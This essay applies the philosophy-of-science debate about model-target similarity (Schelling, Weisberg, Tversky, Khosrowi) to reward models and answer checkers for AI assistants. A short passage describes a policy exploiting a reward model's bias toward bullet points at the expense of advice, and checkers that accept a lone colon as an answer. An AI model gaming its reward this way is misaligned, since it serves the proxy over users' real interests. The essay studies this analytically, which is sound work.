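# How a model must relate to its target: identity, closeness and similarity, with reward models as the test case

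## What a model, its target and their features are

A model is an object, an equation or a program that people study or use in place of something else. Engineers put a small aeroplane in a wind tunnel to learn at what angle the full-sized one will stall. Economists run programs full of simulated traders to learn about stock markets. The thing a model stands for is its target, which may be a whole system or one aspect of it, such as daily swings in share prices.

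No model copies its target in full. A model aeroplane, for example, may have no seats. But a model must get something right about its target, and philosophers of science have argued for decades about what relation between the two that requires. Some say they must be similar, and others say they must share a structure, so that the parts of one map onto the parts of the other. Khosrowi (2018), in *Getting Serious about Shared Features*, argued that both camps look for a single relation where there are several. A feature, in this debate, is any property of a model or target that matters to the comparison between them. On Khosrowi's view, the two may have exactly the same feature, values that are close enough, features that are alike in kind, or the same structure. The relation a model needs depends on the kind of feature, the kind of model and the purpose.

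The problem also arises in practice, in artificial intelligence. Developers of AI assistants train a second program, called a reward model, on human judgements and use it to score the assistant's answers. The reward model stands in for what people want, and the assistant learns from its scores. So it matters how a reward model has to relate to its target, and the older debate about scientific models is a sensible place to start.

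### Schelling's board and Philadelphia

In the 2010 census, about 44% of Philadelphia's residents were African American, 39% white, 12.5% Latino and 5.4% Asian. Figures for individual census tracts show racial clusters by neighbourhood, which these citywide totals don't show. Weisberg (2012), in *Getting Serious About Similarity*, compares the city with a model that the economist Thomas Schelling devised to find out whether a city could segregate even if its residents had no strong wish to live apart.

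The original model is a chessboard with dimes and nickels on it. Each coin represents a resident, the type of coin represents the resident's group, and each square is a place to live. Some squares are left empty. A coin's neighbours are the coins on the squares that touch its own, so it has at most eight. A coin counts as satisfied if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own type. The player scatters the coins at random, then goes through them one at a time, moving each unsatisfied coin to the nearest empty square, until every coin is satisfied. Weisberg shows a computer version with 2,000 agents on a 51-by-51 grid. It settled after 14 time steps, by which time the randomly scattered agents had formed segregated clusters.

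The figure of 30% needs some care, because Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, found only slight segregation when each piece demanded that about one-third of its neighbours be like itself. There were fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. Schelling worked by hand on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, with 138 pieces. Segregation was much stronger when every piece demanded that half its neighbours be like itself. In one run, the average share of like neighbours rose from about half to about four-fifths, and the share of pieces with no unlike neighbour rose from roughly 10% to 40%.

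Part of this disagreement may be arithmetic. Neighbours come in whole numbers, so a coin with eight neighbours needs three of its own type to reach 30%. Schelling's "about one-third" rule required only two out of eight, so the 30% threshold is stricter in this case despite being the lower figure. The movement rules also differ. Schelling's pieces moved to the nearest empty square that met their demand, while Weisberg's move to the nearest empty square, whether or not it does. Weisberg calls the result robust across many such changes. That seems fair for the general pattern, but less safe for the claim that very small preferences are enough.

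The board and the city both contain clusters of a single group, so clustering is a shared feature. The board is a perfect grid, but even Philadelphia's straight streets don't form one. Khosrowi calls a feature that only the model has extraneous. The number of groups is another mismatch, since the board has two and the census counts at least four. Missed features are those that only the target has. Schelling himself listed the big ones, which are organised discrimination, both legal and illegal, and the economic process that separates rich from poor and, because income goes with colour, white from black. He allowed that his own topic might rank third behind these as a social concern. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about.

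One can accept that verdict and still think the board is a good model of something. Weisberg divides features into attributes and mechanisms. Attributes are a system's states and patterns, such as how clustered the board is at the end or how small clusters grow into larger ones. Mechanisms are the rules that produce the attributes, which on the board are the 30% threshold and the movement rule. The board does well on attributes. Weisberg holds that, with the right threshold, it could reproduce whatever level of contact between the groups a census-taker observed. But its mechanisms are a poor match, because real people almost certainly do not all follow one simple rule.

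Whether that matters depends on the question. Schelling offered what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation, which shows that a mechanism could produce a pattern. For that purpose, the model's pattern has to match the target's, but its mechanism only has to be plausible. Someone who wants to know why Philadelphia in particular is segregated needs the mechanism to match too. Weisberg includes this distinction between pattern and mechanism in his score of a model's overall similarity to its target.

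### Standing for something and getting it right

The board misses much of Philadelphia but is still a model of it, because what makes something a representation of a target is a separate question from what makes the representation accurate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* calls the first the constitution question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016) points out that an inaccurate representation is still a representation. For example, J. J. Thomson's model of the atom was wrong, but it was still a model of the atom.

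The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a thought experiment to separate likeness from representation. An ant crawls over a patch of sand, and its trail happens to look like Winston Churchill. Putnam argued that the ant has not drawn Churchill, because it has never seen him, did not intend to draw him and has no causal connection with him. A passer-by might use the trail as a picture of Churchill, but the likeness alone does not make it one. Nelson Goodman also argued that likeness is not enough for representation. Likeness, as people ordinarily think of it, runs in both directions, but representation does not. A photograph represents the cracks in an aeroplane's wing without the wing representing the photograph.

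Conversely, an object can represent something it hardly resembles. Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen claim that a salt shaker on the dinner table can represent Madagascar as long as somebody stipulates that it does. Critics doubt that stipulation is enough, and object that nobody could learn anything about Madagascar from the salt shaker. The second objection seems more damaging for models, since people use them to draw conclusions about their targets. Still, both examples suggest that whether an object is a representation depends largely on what people do with it. If so, the role of the right sort of likeness is to make the conclusions true.

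Identity, closeness, similarity and sameness of structure are relations of that sort. They bear on how accurate a model is, and we don't need any of them to explain why Schelling's coins represent a city.

Poznic (2017), in *Models in Science and Engineering*, describes the split as the standard approach but rejects it. He treats "representation" as a word that implies success, as "proof" does. A model is "representational" if someone uses it with the intention of representing a target adequately, and it becomes "representative" only if it succeeds. On this view, models of the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, are only attempts at representation, because there is no ether. Much of this disagreement is about how to use the word "representation". On either usage, we still have to explain what separates a successful model from a failed attempt, which is the question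 about accuracy.

### Four kinds of feature

Features can be sorted into attributes and mechanisms. They can also be sorted by how one would check whether they match, a distinction that comes from Khosrowi's discussion and cuts across the first.

Some features are categorical, meaning they are either present or absent, or fall into one of several fixed classes. Khosrowi's example is whether the agents in an economic model have rational preferences. Other features are quantitative, such as the dimensions of the aeroplane in the wind tunnel or the speed at which simulated traders learn. Differences in quantitative features can be measured, so it makes sense to ask how far off the model is, which it usually doesn't for rational preferences.

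A qualitative feature has no agreed scale, and people recognise it by judgement. Khosrowi gives the example of a DNA strand with a T-shaped junction. A biologist can see that a junction in a computer model is T-shaped in much the way that the real one is, but nobody has a useful unit of T-shapedness. A loose definition of the shape will count useless junctions as the same, while a tight one will exclude useful junctions. Structural features are patterns of relations among parts, and the simplest example is an ordering. If someone ranked the neighbourhoods of a city from most to least segregated, the ranking would be a structural feature of the city, and a model could reproduce it while getting every percentage wrong.

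The borders between these kinds are not sharp. Khosrowi groups some categorical characteristics, such as types of behaviour that can come about in many different ways, with the qualitative ones. The same fact can also change its kind depending on how it is described. Schelling counted like and unlike neighbours on his board, which gives a quantity for segregation, but he also judged by eye how striking the pattern was. He did not fully trust his eye. Anyone who insists on finding "homogeneous neighborhoods" in randomness will find them, so he printed a random scatter for comparison. Somebody therefore has to decide how to describe a model and its target before asking whether they match. Weisberg says that scientists compare a model with a system after context and earlier practice have settled how to break both into parts and properties.

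### How developers build a reward model

Suppose a hospital group wants an assistant that answers patients' questions. This example is invented, but it follows the usual procedure. A patient asks whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Answer A explains briefly and kindly that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these tablets less effective, tells her to check with a pharmacist first, and cites a real guideline. Answer B gives the same advice in a scolding tone and is three times as long. Answer C warmly tells her not to worry and cites a made-up journal article.

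The developers show people pairs of such answers and ask which is better. They collect a large number of these choices, over many questions. Then they train a program to give each answer a single number, its score, in such a way that the scores account for the choices. Write r(a) for the score of answer a. The link between scores and choices is a formula that carries the names of the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

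P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

The formula above assumes that every answer has a positive strength and that the chance that a beats b is a's share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is exp(r), that share is exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))), and dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) gives the formula.

Suppose the program gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 1. The gap is 2, and 1/(1 + exp(-2)) is about 0.88, so the reward model predicts that people will prefer A to B about 88% of the time. A gap of 0 would mean 50%, and a gap of -2 would mean 12%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 103 and 101 would also give 88%.

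Training adjusts the program's internal settings bit by bit to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by lowering a total penalty. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's choice. In this example, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose A and about 2.13 if the person chose B.

The formula also assumes that people's preferences fit on a single scale. Each answer gets one score, so the gaps between scores add up. If A scores 2 more than B and B scores 1 more than C, then A must score 3 more than C, which means people prefer A to C 95% of the time. No set of scores can fit a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

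Once the reward model is ready, the developers use it to train the assistant's policy, which is the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Here, an action is an answer and a situation is a patient's question. The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the assistant's initial behaviour. They use a reward model so that no person needs to read the answers at this stage. The reward model is a proxy, a measure that people use in place of the thing they care about.

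Suppose, as a counterpart to Putnam's ant, that someone wrote a program to count polite phrases in emails, and its counts happen to match patients' preferences among answers. The match doesn't make the program a model of those preferences, but it becomes one when a developer uses it to stand in for them. A reward model with terrible scores is still a model of what people want, which is why we can call its scores wrong.

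### Which target, and what the policy does to the model

Schelling's critics can at least agree on where Philadelphia is. What a reward model's target is remains disputed, and there are three serious candidates.

Suppose most people who compared B with C picked C, because it was friendly and they did not look up the article it cites. If the target is the recorded choices, a reward model that scores B at 1 and C at 0 has made a mistake. If the target is people's considered preferences, meaning what they would choose if they knew the facts and had time to think, the same scores may well be right, since few patients would want false reassurance with an invented reference. The target could also be the designer's intention. Perhaps the hospital never wanted its assistant to advise on drug combinations, in which case an answer that only referred the patient to a pharmacist should score higher than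 A, B and C.

Each candidate for the reward model's target has a problem. Recorded choices are easy to check against, but they include every mistake and shortcut of the people who made them. Considered preferences are closer to what matters, but nobody has a record of them. For some pairs of answers they may not even exist, in which case the reward model, like a model of the ether, has no real target. Designers can write down their intentions, though it is fair to ask why patients should have to accept them. The training procedure does not settle which candidate is the target, because it fits the model to recorded choices and developers hope that the model will also match considered preferences and designers' intentions.

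Science has a version of this problem. On one reading of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory's models are judged against structured records of data, and scientific practice needs no further relation between those records and the world. This is rather like treating recorded choices as a reward model's whole target. The position may be easier to hold in astronomy than in medicine, because a bad answer can hurt a patient even if it agrees with the records.

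Reward models also differ from most scientific models because developers change the policy to suit the reward model, whereas Philadelphia did not change to suit Schelling's coins. Training searches for answers that score highly, so an error too rare to show up in a test can end up in the answers that the policy favours. In a case study of organs on chips (small devices in which living cells imitate an organ), Poznic distinguishes two directions of fit, representation and design. If a model represents a target, a mismatch is a fault in the model, whereas if engineers build something to a design, a mismatch is a fault in what they built. Both directions apply to a reward model, which should fit what people want and which developers then make the policy fit. This makes reward models very different from Schelling's board but not unique, because engineers who shape a wing according to wind-tunnel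 results use a model in a similar way.

### The patients' assistant, feature by feature

The hospital's reward model has a feature of each kind that we can compare with its target, which we assume in this example to be patients' considered preferences.

Whether a cited source exists is categorical, not a matter of degree. Answer A cites a real guideline, while answer C cites an article that does not exist. Patients who know this distinguish between the two cases, and the reward model either makes the same distinction or fails to.

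How much length counts against quality is a quantitative feature. Patients will accept a longer answer if it is better, so there is some rate at which they trade extra words for better advice. The reward model also has a rate, whether or not anyone intended it, because it takes off a certain number of points for each extra hundred words and adds a certain number for a useful warning. The two rates can be close or far apart.

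Tact is qualitative. Most readers would notice at once that answer B lacks it, but they would struggle to say by how much. Someone could invent a tact scale from 1 to 10, but two nurses using it might reasonably disagree about whether an answer deserves a 6.

The ranking of the answers is a structural feature. The reward model gives A, B and C scores of 3, 1 and 0, so it ranks A above B and B above C. Patients who rank the answers in the same order share that feature, even if they have never scored them.

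All of these can be attributes, because they show in the pattern of the scores. A mechanism produces that pattern, and different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, as in Philadelphia. A reward model might put C last because C's source does not exist, or because C is the shortest of the three.

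## Scoring a model by the features it shares with its target

Most models match their targets in some features but not others. Judging how good a model is overall, or which of two models is better, requires weighing the matches against the mismatches.

In 1988, the philosopher Ronald Giere proposed that a model resembles its target in certain respects and to certain degrees. *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality* (Giere, 2004) illustrates this with the model of DNA that James Watson built out of tin and cardboard. Watson's model resembled DNA in its physical structure, not in its material, and the resemblance was only rough, since the model's angles differed a little from the bonding angles that later experiments found. They were close enough to conclude that DNA is a double helix. The respects that matter also depend on the model's purpose. A scientist who studies Brownian motion, the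 jittering of tiny particles in a liquid, treats water as a collection of molecules, whereas one who studies flow through pipes does better to treat it as a continuous fluid.

Giere insisted on specifying the respects and degrees in which a model is similar to its target, because anything is similar to anything else in some way. Goodman made the same point with a green square, a red square and a red circle, no two of which are obviously the most alike. W. V. O. Quine went further, calling the notion of similarity "logically repugnant" and claiming that mature sciences do without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Giere's account remains empty until someone specifies the respects and degrees.

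Giere (2002), in *How Models Are Used To Represent Physical Reality*, left that job to the people who use the model. He thought nobody needs a general account of similarity, as long as scientists can tell what counts as similar enough in each respect. Weisberg thinks Giere is on the right track but says he gives few details about how similarity depends on context or how to evaluate judgements of similarity. Giere's position seems reasonable for Watson, who cared mainly about one respect, but it is less helpful to someone choosing between two models that get different things right.

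### Tversky's contrast formula

Weisberg took the missing details from psychology. Its leading theories in the 1970s treated similarity as closeness in a space. A colour, for instance, is a point with coordinates for lightness, hue and saturation, and two colours are similar if their points are close together.

Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, doubted that similarity can always be represented as distance. Distance may suit colours and tones, but he thought that people compare faces, countries and personalities by many qualitative features rather than a few measurable dimensions. Judgements of similarity also seem to break the rules of distance. Distance is the same in both directions, yet people say that an ellipse is like a circle and rarely that a circle is like an ellipse. And if a is near b and b is near c, a can't be very far from c. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica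 is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

He therefore described each object by a set of features. If A is the set of features that object a has and B is the set that object b has, the similarity of a to b is:

S(a,b) = θf(A∩B) - αf(A-B) - βf(B-A)

A∩B contains the features that both objects have, A-B those that only a has, and B-A those that only b has. The function f assigns each set of features a number for how much it stands out, which can depend on factors such as familiarity and intensity. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β control how much the common features add to similarity and how much the features unique to each object subtract from it. If θ is 1 and the other weights are 0, only the common features count, and if θ is 0 and the others are 1, only the differences do.

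Tversky proved that if people's ordering of pairs, from least to most similar, meets five assumptions, some choice of f and the weights in this formula will reproduce that ordering. One assumption is that similarity rises when two objects gain a common feature or lose a feature that sets them apart. The letter E should therefore be more similar to F than to I. Another assumption is that the joint effect of any two of the formula's three parts does not depend on the third.

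The formula allows similarity to differ by direction. Tversky reasoned that when people ask how similar a is to b, they focus on a, so features only a has count for more than features only b has, and α is larger than β. As an invented example, suppose North Korea and China have 10 features in common, North Korea has 2 that China lacks, and China, the more prominent country, has 6 that North Korea lacks. Let each feature count as 1, with θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The similarity of North Korea to China is 10 - 2 - 3 = 5, while the similarity of China to North Korea is 10 - 6 - 1 = 3. In general, the difference between the two directions is (α - β)(f(B-A) - f(A-B)). It is zero if α equals β, or if the features unique to each object stand out equally.

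When Tversky asked 69 Israeli students which phrase they preferred, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" over the reverse. To test judgements as well as wording, he had two groups of 77 students rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair reversed between groups. Ratings were higher on average when the question was how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one. He and Yoav Cohen found the same asymmetry without ratings when they flashed pairs of letters on a noisy screen and asked people whether the two were identical. One letter in each pair was a standard that people knew in advance. They mistook the other letter for the standard 17.1% of the time when it was part of the standard, as F is part of E, and 12.4% of the time when it contained the standard.

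Counting features also predicts similarity moderately well. Tversky had one group list the features of 12 vehicles, such as buses and sleds, and another group rate how similar the vehicles were. The ratings correlated at 0.68 with the number of features the two vehicles shared, and at -0.36 with the number that only one of them had.

### From countries to models

Weisberg put a model m in the place of a and its target t in the place of b. A-B then becomes the set of extraneous features, and B-A the set of missed ones. He split each part of the formula into attributes and mechanisms, so that a modeller can weight the two separately. He also replaced the subtraction with a ratio, a form that Tversky had considered too. If all weights are equal, the result is:

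S(m,t) = shared / (shared + extraneous + missed)

Each word here stands for a number of features, counting attributes and mechanisms together. The score is 0 if the model and target share nothing on the list and 1 if they share everything. Weisberg regards the scores in between as an advantage over accounts based on isomorphism, a one-to-one mapping between two structures that preserves all their relations. A model is either isomorphic to its target or not, so isomorphism can't be used to measure gradual improvement.

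Weisberg presents the ratio as a way to standardise the scale, but it can also change how models rank. Suppose a target has 8 features. The first model shares 6 of them and adds 2 of its own, and the second shares 5 and adds none. Subtraction gives a tie, since 6 - 2 - 2 and 5 - 0 - 3 both equal 2. The ratio gives the first model 0.60 and the second 0.625.

*Holistic Modeling*, a paper critical of Weisberg's account, shows that the equal-weight score is the Jaccard coefficient, a standard statistic for the overlap between two sets. If a feature is drawn at random from all those that the model or the target has, the score is the chance that both have it. Swapping the model and the target does not change the score, so it lacks the asymmetry that Tversky wanted. Getting that asymmetry requires different weights for extraneous and missed features.

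Consider the hospital's reward model again, and suppose that its developers compare it with patients' considered preferences on ten features.

| | Attributes | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | Lower scores for invented sources, for scolding and for needless length; higher scores for safety warnings, for advice to ask a pharmacist and for plain words | None |
| Extraneous | Higher scores for bullet points | Marking down answers with invented sources because they are short |
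| Missed | Higher scores for listing emergency symptoms | Marking down answers with invented sources because the sources don't exist |

With 6 shared features, 2 extraneous ones and 2 missed ones, the model scores 6/10, or 0.60. But equal weights make rewarding bullet points as serious an error as failing to reward the mention of emergency symptoms. If the developers give emergency symptoms a weight of 5 and leave everything else at 1, the missed features weigh 6 in total and the score drops to 6/14, about 0.43. If they give the weight of 5 to a shared feature instead, such as lower scores for invented sources, the score rises to 10/14, about 0.71.

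The score also depends on how finely the developers divide the features. If they list chest pain, a swollen face and black stools as three features instead of one, then with equal weights the score falls from 0.60 to 0.50 (6/12), although the reward model has not changed. Weisberg accepts that changing the list of features can change how similar a model is to its target. He doesn't see this as a disadvantage, because on his account similarity depends partly on what the modeller intends.

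### Where the weights come from

With all its weights in place, Weisberg's formula is still shared / (shared + extraneous + missed), but each of the three is now a weighted sum:

shared = θf(Ma∩Ta) + ρf(Mm∩Tm)

extraneous = αf(Ma-Ta) + βf(Mm-Tm)

missed = γf(Ta-Ma) + δf(Tm-Mm)

M and T are the features of the model and the target, and the subscripts a and m mark attributes and mechanisms. The function f now weights features by their importance, while the six Greek letters weight groups of features, such as the mechanisms that the target has and the model lacks (δ).

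Weisberg suggests that scientists give most features a weight of 1 and a few special ones a higher weight. Sometimes they can use an established theory to identify the special ones, as they do with fluid mechanics for models of the atmosphere. Biology and the social sciences often lack a rich enough theory, and there he expects reasonable people to disagree. He also assumes that a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights, though critics doubt that weights are always independent in this way. Without that assumption, the developers in the example would need a weight for each of the 1,024 subsets of their ten features.

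The Greek letters depend on the modeller's goal. In what Weisberg calls hyperaccurate modelling, the goal is to capture every feature of the target and add none, so all six groups count. In how-possibly modelling, such as Schelling's, the mechanisms get zero weight, because they only have to be plausible. With bars to indicate the number of features in a set, the score becomes:

|Ma∩Ta| / (|Ma∩Ta| + |Ma-Ta|)

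The hospital's reward model would get 6/7 on this formula, or about 0.86. Its bad reason for marking down invented sources no longer counts against it, which might suit a developer who only cares whether the model's scores are correct.

However, this formula omits missed attributes (those the target has and the model lacks) as well as mechanisms. The reward model would score 0.86 whether the emergency symptoms had a weight of 5 or 500. This looks like a mistake, because Weisberg, in *Validating Idealized Models*, describes a good how-possibly model as one that shares many of the target's attributes and does not lack too many. If we put missed attributes back and give the emergency symptoms a weight of 5, the score falls to 0.50 (6/12).

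The philosopher Wendy Parker raised a different problem with how-possibly modelling. Weisberg had claimed that every feature on the list has some importance. Parker argued that, if so, unimportant mechanisms should be left off the list rather than given a weight of zero. Weisberg (2015), in *Biology and Philosophy symposium on Simulation and Similarity*, replied that the choice of target determines which features are on the list, while the kind of modelling determines their weights. This seems a fair answer, since it lets two people with different goals score the same model against the same list.

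For example, ecologists have used two models to study why the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe were patchy. The Wissel model is a flat grid on which each cell passes from open ground to pioneer trees such as birch, then mixed forest, then mature beech, and back to open ground. When an old beech falls, strong sunlight reaches the trunk of its neighbour to the north, which may then die too. From a random start, this rule is enough to produce patches. The later BEFORE model adds four height layers and storms that topple the tallest trees.

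When the Wissel model is scored against a full list of forest features, it misses everything to do with height. Weisberg thinks it would be wrong to call the model incorrect about height, because it does not try to represent height. An ecologist who only wants the main cause of patchiness can give the missed features no weight. Weisberg calls this minimal modelling. Extraneous features count against the model, but missed ones generally don't, as long as the model includes a main cause of the pattern.

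The builders of BEFORE knew which attributes they wanted, including a mostly closed canopy and patches at different stages of development, but they did not know which mechanisms caused the patchiness. They used the model to find out. Weisberg concedes that scientists can discover during a project that they have given a feature too much or too little weight. So a score worked out early may rest on weights that the scientists later revise.

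### What the score is an account of

Parker also asked what Weisberg's formula is meant to explain. It could explain why successful models succeed, what relation generally holds between models and their targets, or what underlies scientists' judgements about how similar a model is to its target. Parker thought Weisberg had conflated these. Weisberg replied that his account addresses all three.

Weisberg's case is easiest to make for the general relation. With no features or weights filled in, the formula describes infinitely many possible relations, and he argues that at least one of them almost certainly holds between a model and its target. That may be true, but it is hardly more informative than Giere's remark that anything is similar to anything else.

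Weisberg claims that scientists could work out the grounds for their judgements if they disagreed, not that they do the sum in their heads. The formula is probably most useful for finding where they disagree. If one developer scores the hospital's reward model at 0.60 and another at 0.43, they can go through the list and find that they differ only about emergency symptoms.

Scoring shared features doesn't fit every judgement that scientists make, though. *Holistic Modeling* describes a test of a model of gas exchange in leaves. The test compares the whole pattern of relationships that the model predicts among five variables with the pattern in the data. If the model were right, a mismatch at least as large as the observed one would have a probability of 0.45. The model passes because this is far above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and scientists can reach that verdict without scoring individual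 features.

Khosrowi thinks the most important of the three questions is why successful models succeed. The formula helps less here, because a model can score well in its makers' judgement and still fail. Suppose the developers agree on their list and weights, and their reward model scores 0.95. The assistant could still learn to exploit a feature they gave almost no weight, such as the reward model's bias towards bullet points, and fill its answers with bullet points at the expense of advice. The score can explain success only if the weights reflect what matters for the purpose, whatever the developers believe. Weisberg does say that choosing weights is partly an empirical question, to be settled by reasoning from ends to means. But then that reasoning provides most of the explanation, and the formula only adds up the results.

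### When a feature counts as shared

Even with perfect weights, nobody can use the formula without knowing which features the model and target share. Khosrowi's main objection is that Weisberg never explains what makes a feature shared. Weisberg makes clear how missed features differ from extraneous ones, but not how either differs from shared ones. He also leaves open how scientists should find out whether a feature is shared, whether sharing comes in degrees, and how far it depends on background theory and the modeller's goals. Khosrowi concludes that Weisberg has analysed similarity in terms of a notion that is no clearer than similarity itself.

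The hospital example counted lower scores for needless length as a shared feature. Suppose patients would take off 1 point for every hundred unnecessary words, and the reward model takes off 1.2. If those rates are close enough to count as the same feature, the equal-weight score stays at 0.60. If they aren't, the patients' rate becomes a missed feature and the reward model's rate an extraneous one, which leaves 5 shared features out of 11 and a score of about 0.45. Treating the two rates as different therefore lowers the score almost as much as giving emergency symptoms five times the weight of any other feature, and the formula includes no rule for deciding whether they match.

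## Identity: features that must be exactly the same

Under the strictest rule, a model and its target share a feature only if it is exactly the same in both. If patients would take off 1 point for every hundred needless words, a reward model that takes off 1.2 does not match them, and neither does one that takes off 1.001.

Khosrowi objects that very few useful models would meet this requirement. Models contain idealisations and approximations, so their parameters differ from the true ones and their predictions differ from observations. Suppose a model of a river matches ten measured quantities, such as the depth at various points, to within 1%. Under the identity reading, the model and the river share none of these quantities. Each one counts as both extraneous and missed, so the model's score on Weisberg's formula is 0/(0 + 10 + 10) = 0. A model whose ten values were all wrong by a factor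 of fifty would get the same score.

Weighting the features can't raise the score of a model with no exact matches. If a few features match exactly, giving them heavy weights would raise the score, but Khosrowi points out that important features are no more likely than others to match exactly. The river model might match its target exactly only in the number of bridges. This objection is especially awkward for Weisberg, who rejects isomorphism partly because many successful models are not isomorphic to their targets in any important respect.

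### The Froude number of San Francisco Bay

One of Weisberg's examples is a scale model of San Francisco Bay that the US Army Corps of Engineers built and ran with real water. No length in the model equals the corresponding length in the bay. What engineers try to keep the same in such models is a ratio, and when waves and the water's surface matter, they use the Froude number. It compares the inertia of moving water with the pull of gravity. For water of speed v, a typical length L and gravitational acceleration g, it is:

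Fr = v/√(gL)

Sterrett, in *Scale Modeling*, compares this to geometry. Circles can have different diameters and circumferences, but the ratio of circumference to diameter is the same in all of them. Likewise, two physical systems are similar with respect to some behaviour if the ratios that determine the behaviour have the same values in both. So identity can be a sensible aim even for quantities, if the engineers choose the right ones.

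Modellers rarely achieve exact similarity, though. In a model at one-hundredth scale, the water has to flow at a tenth of its real speed to keep the Froude number the same, because √100 is 10. For turbulence, the ratio that matters is the Reynolds number, which compares inertia with the fluid's internal friction and is proportional to speed times length. Keeping that the same with ordinary water would require 100 times the real speed, so no single speed keeps both numbers the same. Sterrett concludes that most scale models are only approximately similar to their targets, although exact similarity remains well defined.

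Wendy Parker used the Bay Model to question Weisberg's talk of shared features. She argued that if the model's Froude number differs slightly from the real bay's, we would have to say that the model and the bay share the property of having a Froude number within 0.1 of the real bay's. She found it more natural to say that their Froude numbers are similar. Weisberg replied that a feature can be a range. If the bay's Froude number is exactly 1.0, the model shares the feature as long as its own number is between 0.9 and 1.1. He added that any reported number is a range, since 0.10, for example, covers values from about 0.095 to 0.105.

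Whether this reply keeps identity depends on how one draws the range. Someone could fix the ranges in advance, as clothing makers do with sizes, so that all Froude numbers from 0.9 to 1.1 form one class. A model and a bay in that class would then have exactly the same feature. But the borders are arbitrary. A model at 0.91 would match a bay at 1.09, while a model at 1.11 would not, even though it is nine times closer.

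Weisberg centres his range on the target's value. This avoids the problem of borders, but it replaces identity with closeness. If a is the same as b, and b is the same as c, then a must be the same as c. With a range of 0.1 either side, 1.0 matches 1.1 and 1.1 matches 1.2, but 1.0 does not match 1.2. Somebody also still has to decide how wide the range should be.

Weisberg wants features that are either shared or not because critics such as Quine and Goodman demanded an analysis of similarity in terms of something else, and yes-or-no matches seem to provide one. In the Froude case, however, we get the yes or no by measuring a distance and comparing it with a threshold, so the analysis depends on closeness, though it may still succeed.

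### Where nearly the same is not enough

Khosrowi suggests requiring identity for categorical features, which a model cannot get nearly right. For example, a reward model that treats answer C's made-up article as real is wrong. The developers still have to define the classes. If an answer cites a real article but gets the year wrong, they could count the source as real or as invented, as long as they apply the same rule to the model and the target. Identity is the wrong requirement for tact, which has no such fixed classes.

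Khosrowi also asks for identity in some causal models. Social scientists use structural equation models, sets of equations that specify which variables affect which others and by how much, to predict the effects of interventions such as handing out bed nets against malaria. He holds that exact predictions of this kind often seem to require identity in the parts of the mechanism that produce the outcome.

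Suppose, for example, that half the households in a district own bed nets. Each year, 10% of the households with nets and 30% of those without get malaria, or 20% overall. In one model, the nets prevent malaria. In a second model, the nets have no effect, but richer households buy nets and also live further from standing water. Both models can fit the records perfectly. But if health workers give every household a net, the first model predicts that the overall rate will fall to 10%, and the second predicts that it will stay at 20%.

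Khosrowi's demand may still be too strong. If living further from water lowered the rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, a model that left it out would predict the effect of the nets well enough. The model must include exactly the causes that make a difference of the size researchers care about, but the strength of each cause only has to be close. Researchers who only want to know whether nets help or harm need even less. Khosrowi says that a qualitative causal model may only need to include the most important causes and get the direction of their effects right.

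### Checkers for right and wrong answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the learned reward model with a checker, or verifier, which marks each answer as correct (1) or incorrect (0). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of the errors that such checkers make. A checker for mathematics typically compares the final answer with an answer key, and a checker for code runs the program against a set of tests. The target is whether the answer is actually correct, which is a categorical feature, so the checker should agree with it in every case. It can fail by rejecting a correct answer (a false negative) or accepting an incorrect one (a false positive).

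Checkers that compare answers using hand-written rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, a checker may not recognise that 180 minutes is the same as 3 hours. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to questions from four mathematical training sets and had the language model GPT-4o label each as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o agreed closely with two people who labelled 1,000 examples. On answers from a strong model, three popular rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and as many as 22% on a difficult set.

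Looser rules can cause the opposite error. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin's audit of a checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more. A tolerance of one part in ten thousand would have this effect. It would be harmless for a measured length but wrong for a problem that asks how many ways some guests can be seated, where the answer must be identical to the correct one rather than close to it.

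Language models used as checkers can recognise more rephrasings, but they tend to accept more mistakes. Some approve an answer that is only a colon. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison by Cai and colleagues on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. But a reward model tested in another study showed the opposite tendency, accepting only 2.0% of incorrect answers and rejecting 39.2% of correct ones.

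Huang and colleagues also used several checkers to train a policy. When a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected, the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone. The researchers then trained the small model further to make it a better checker. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

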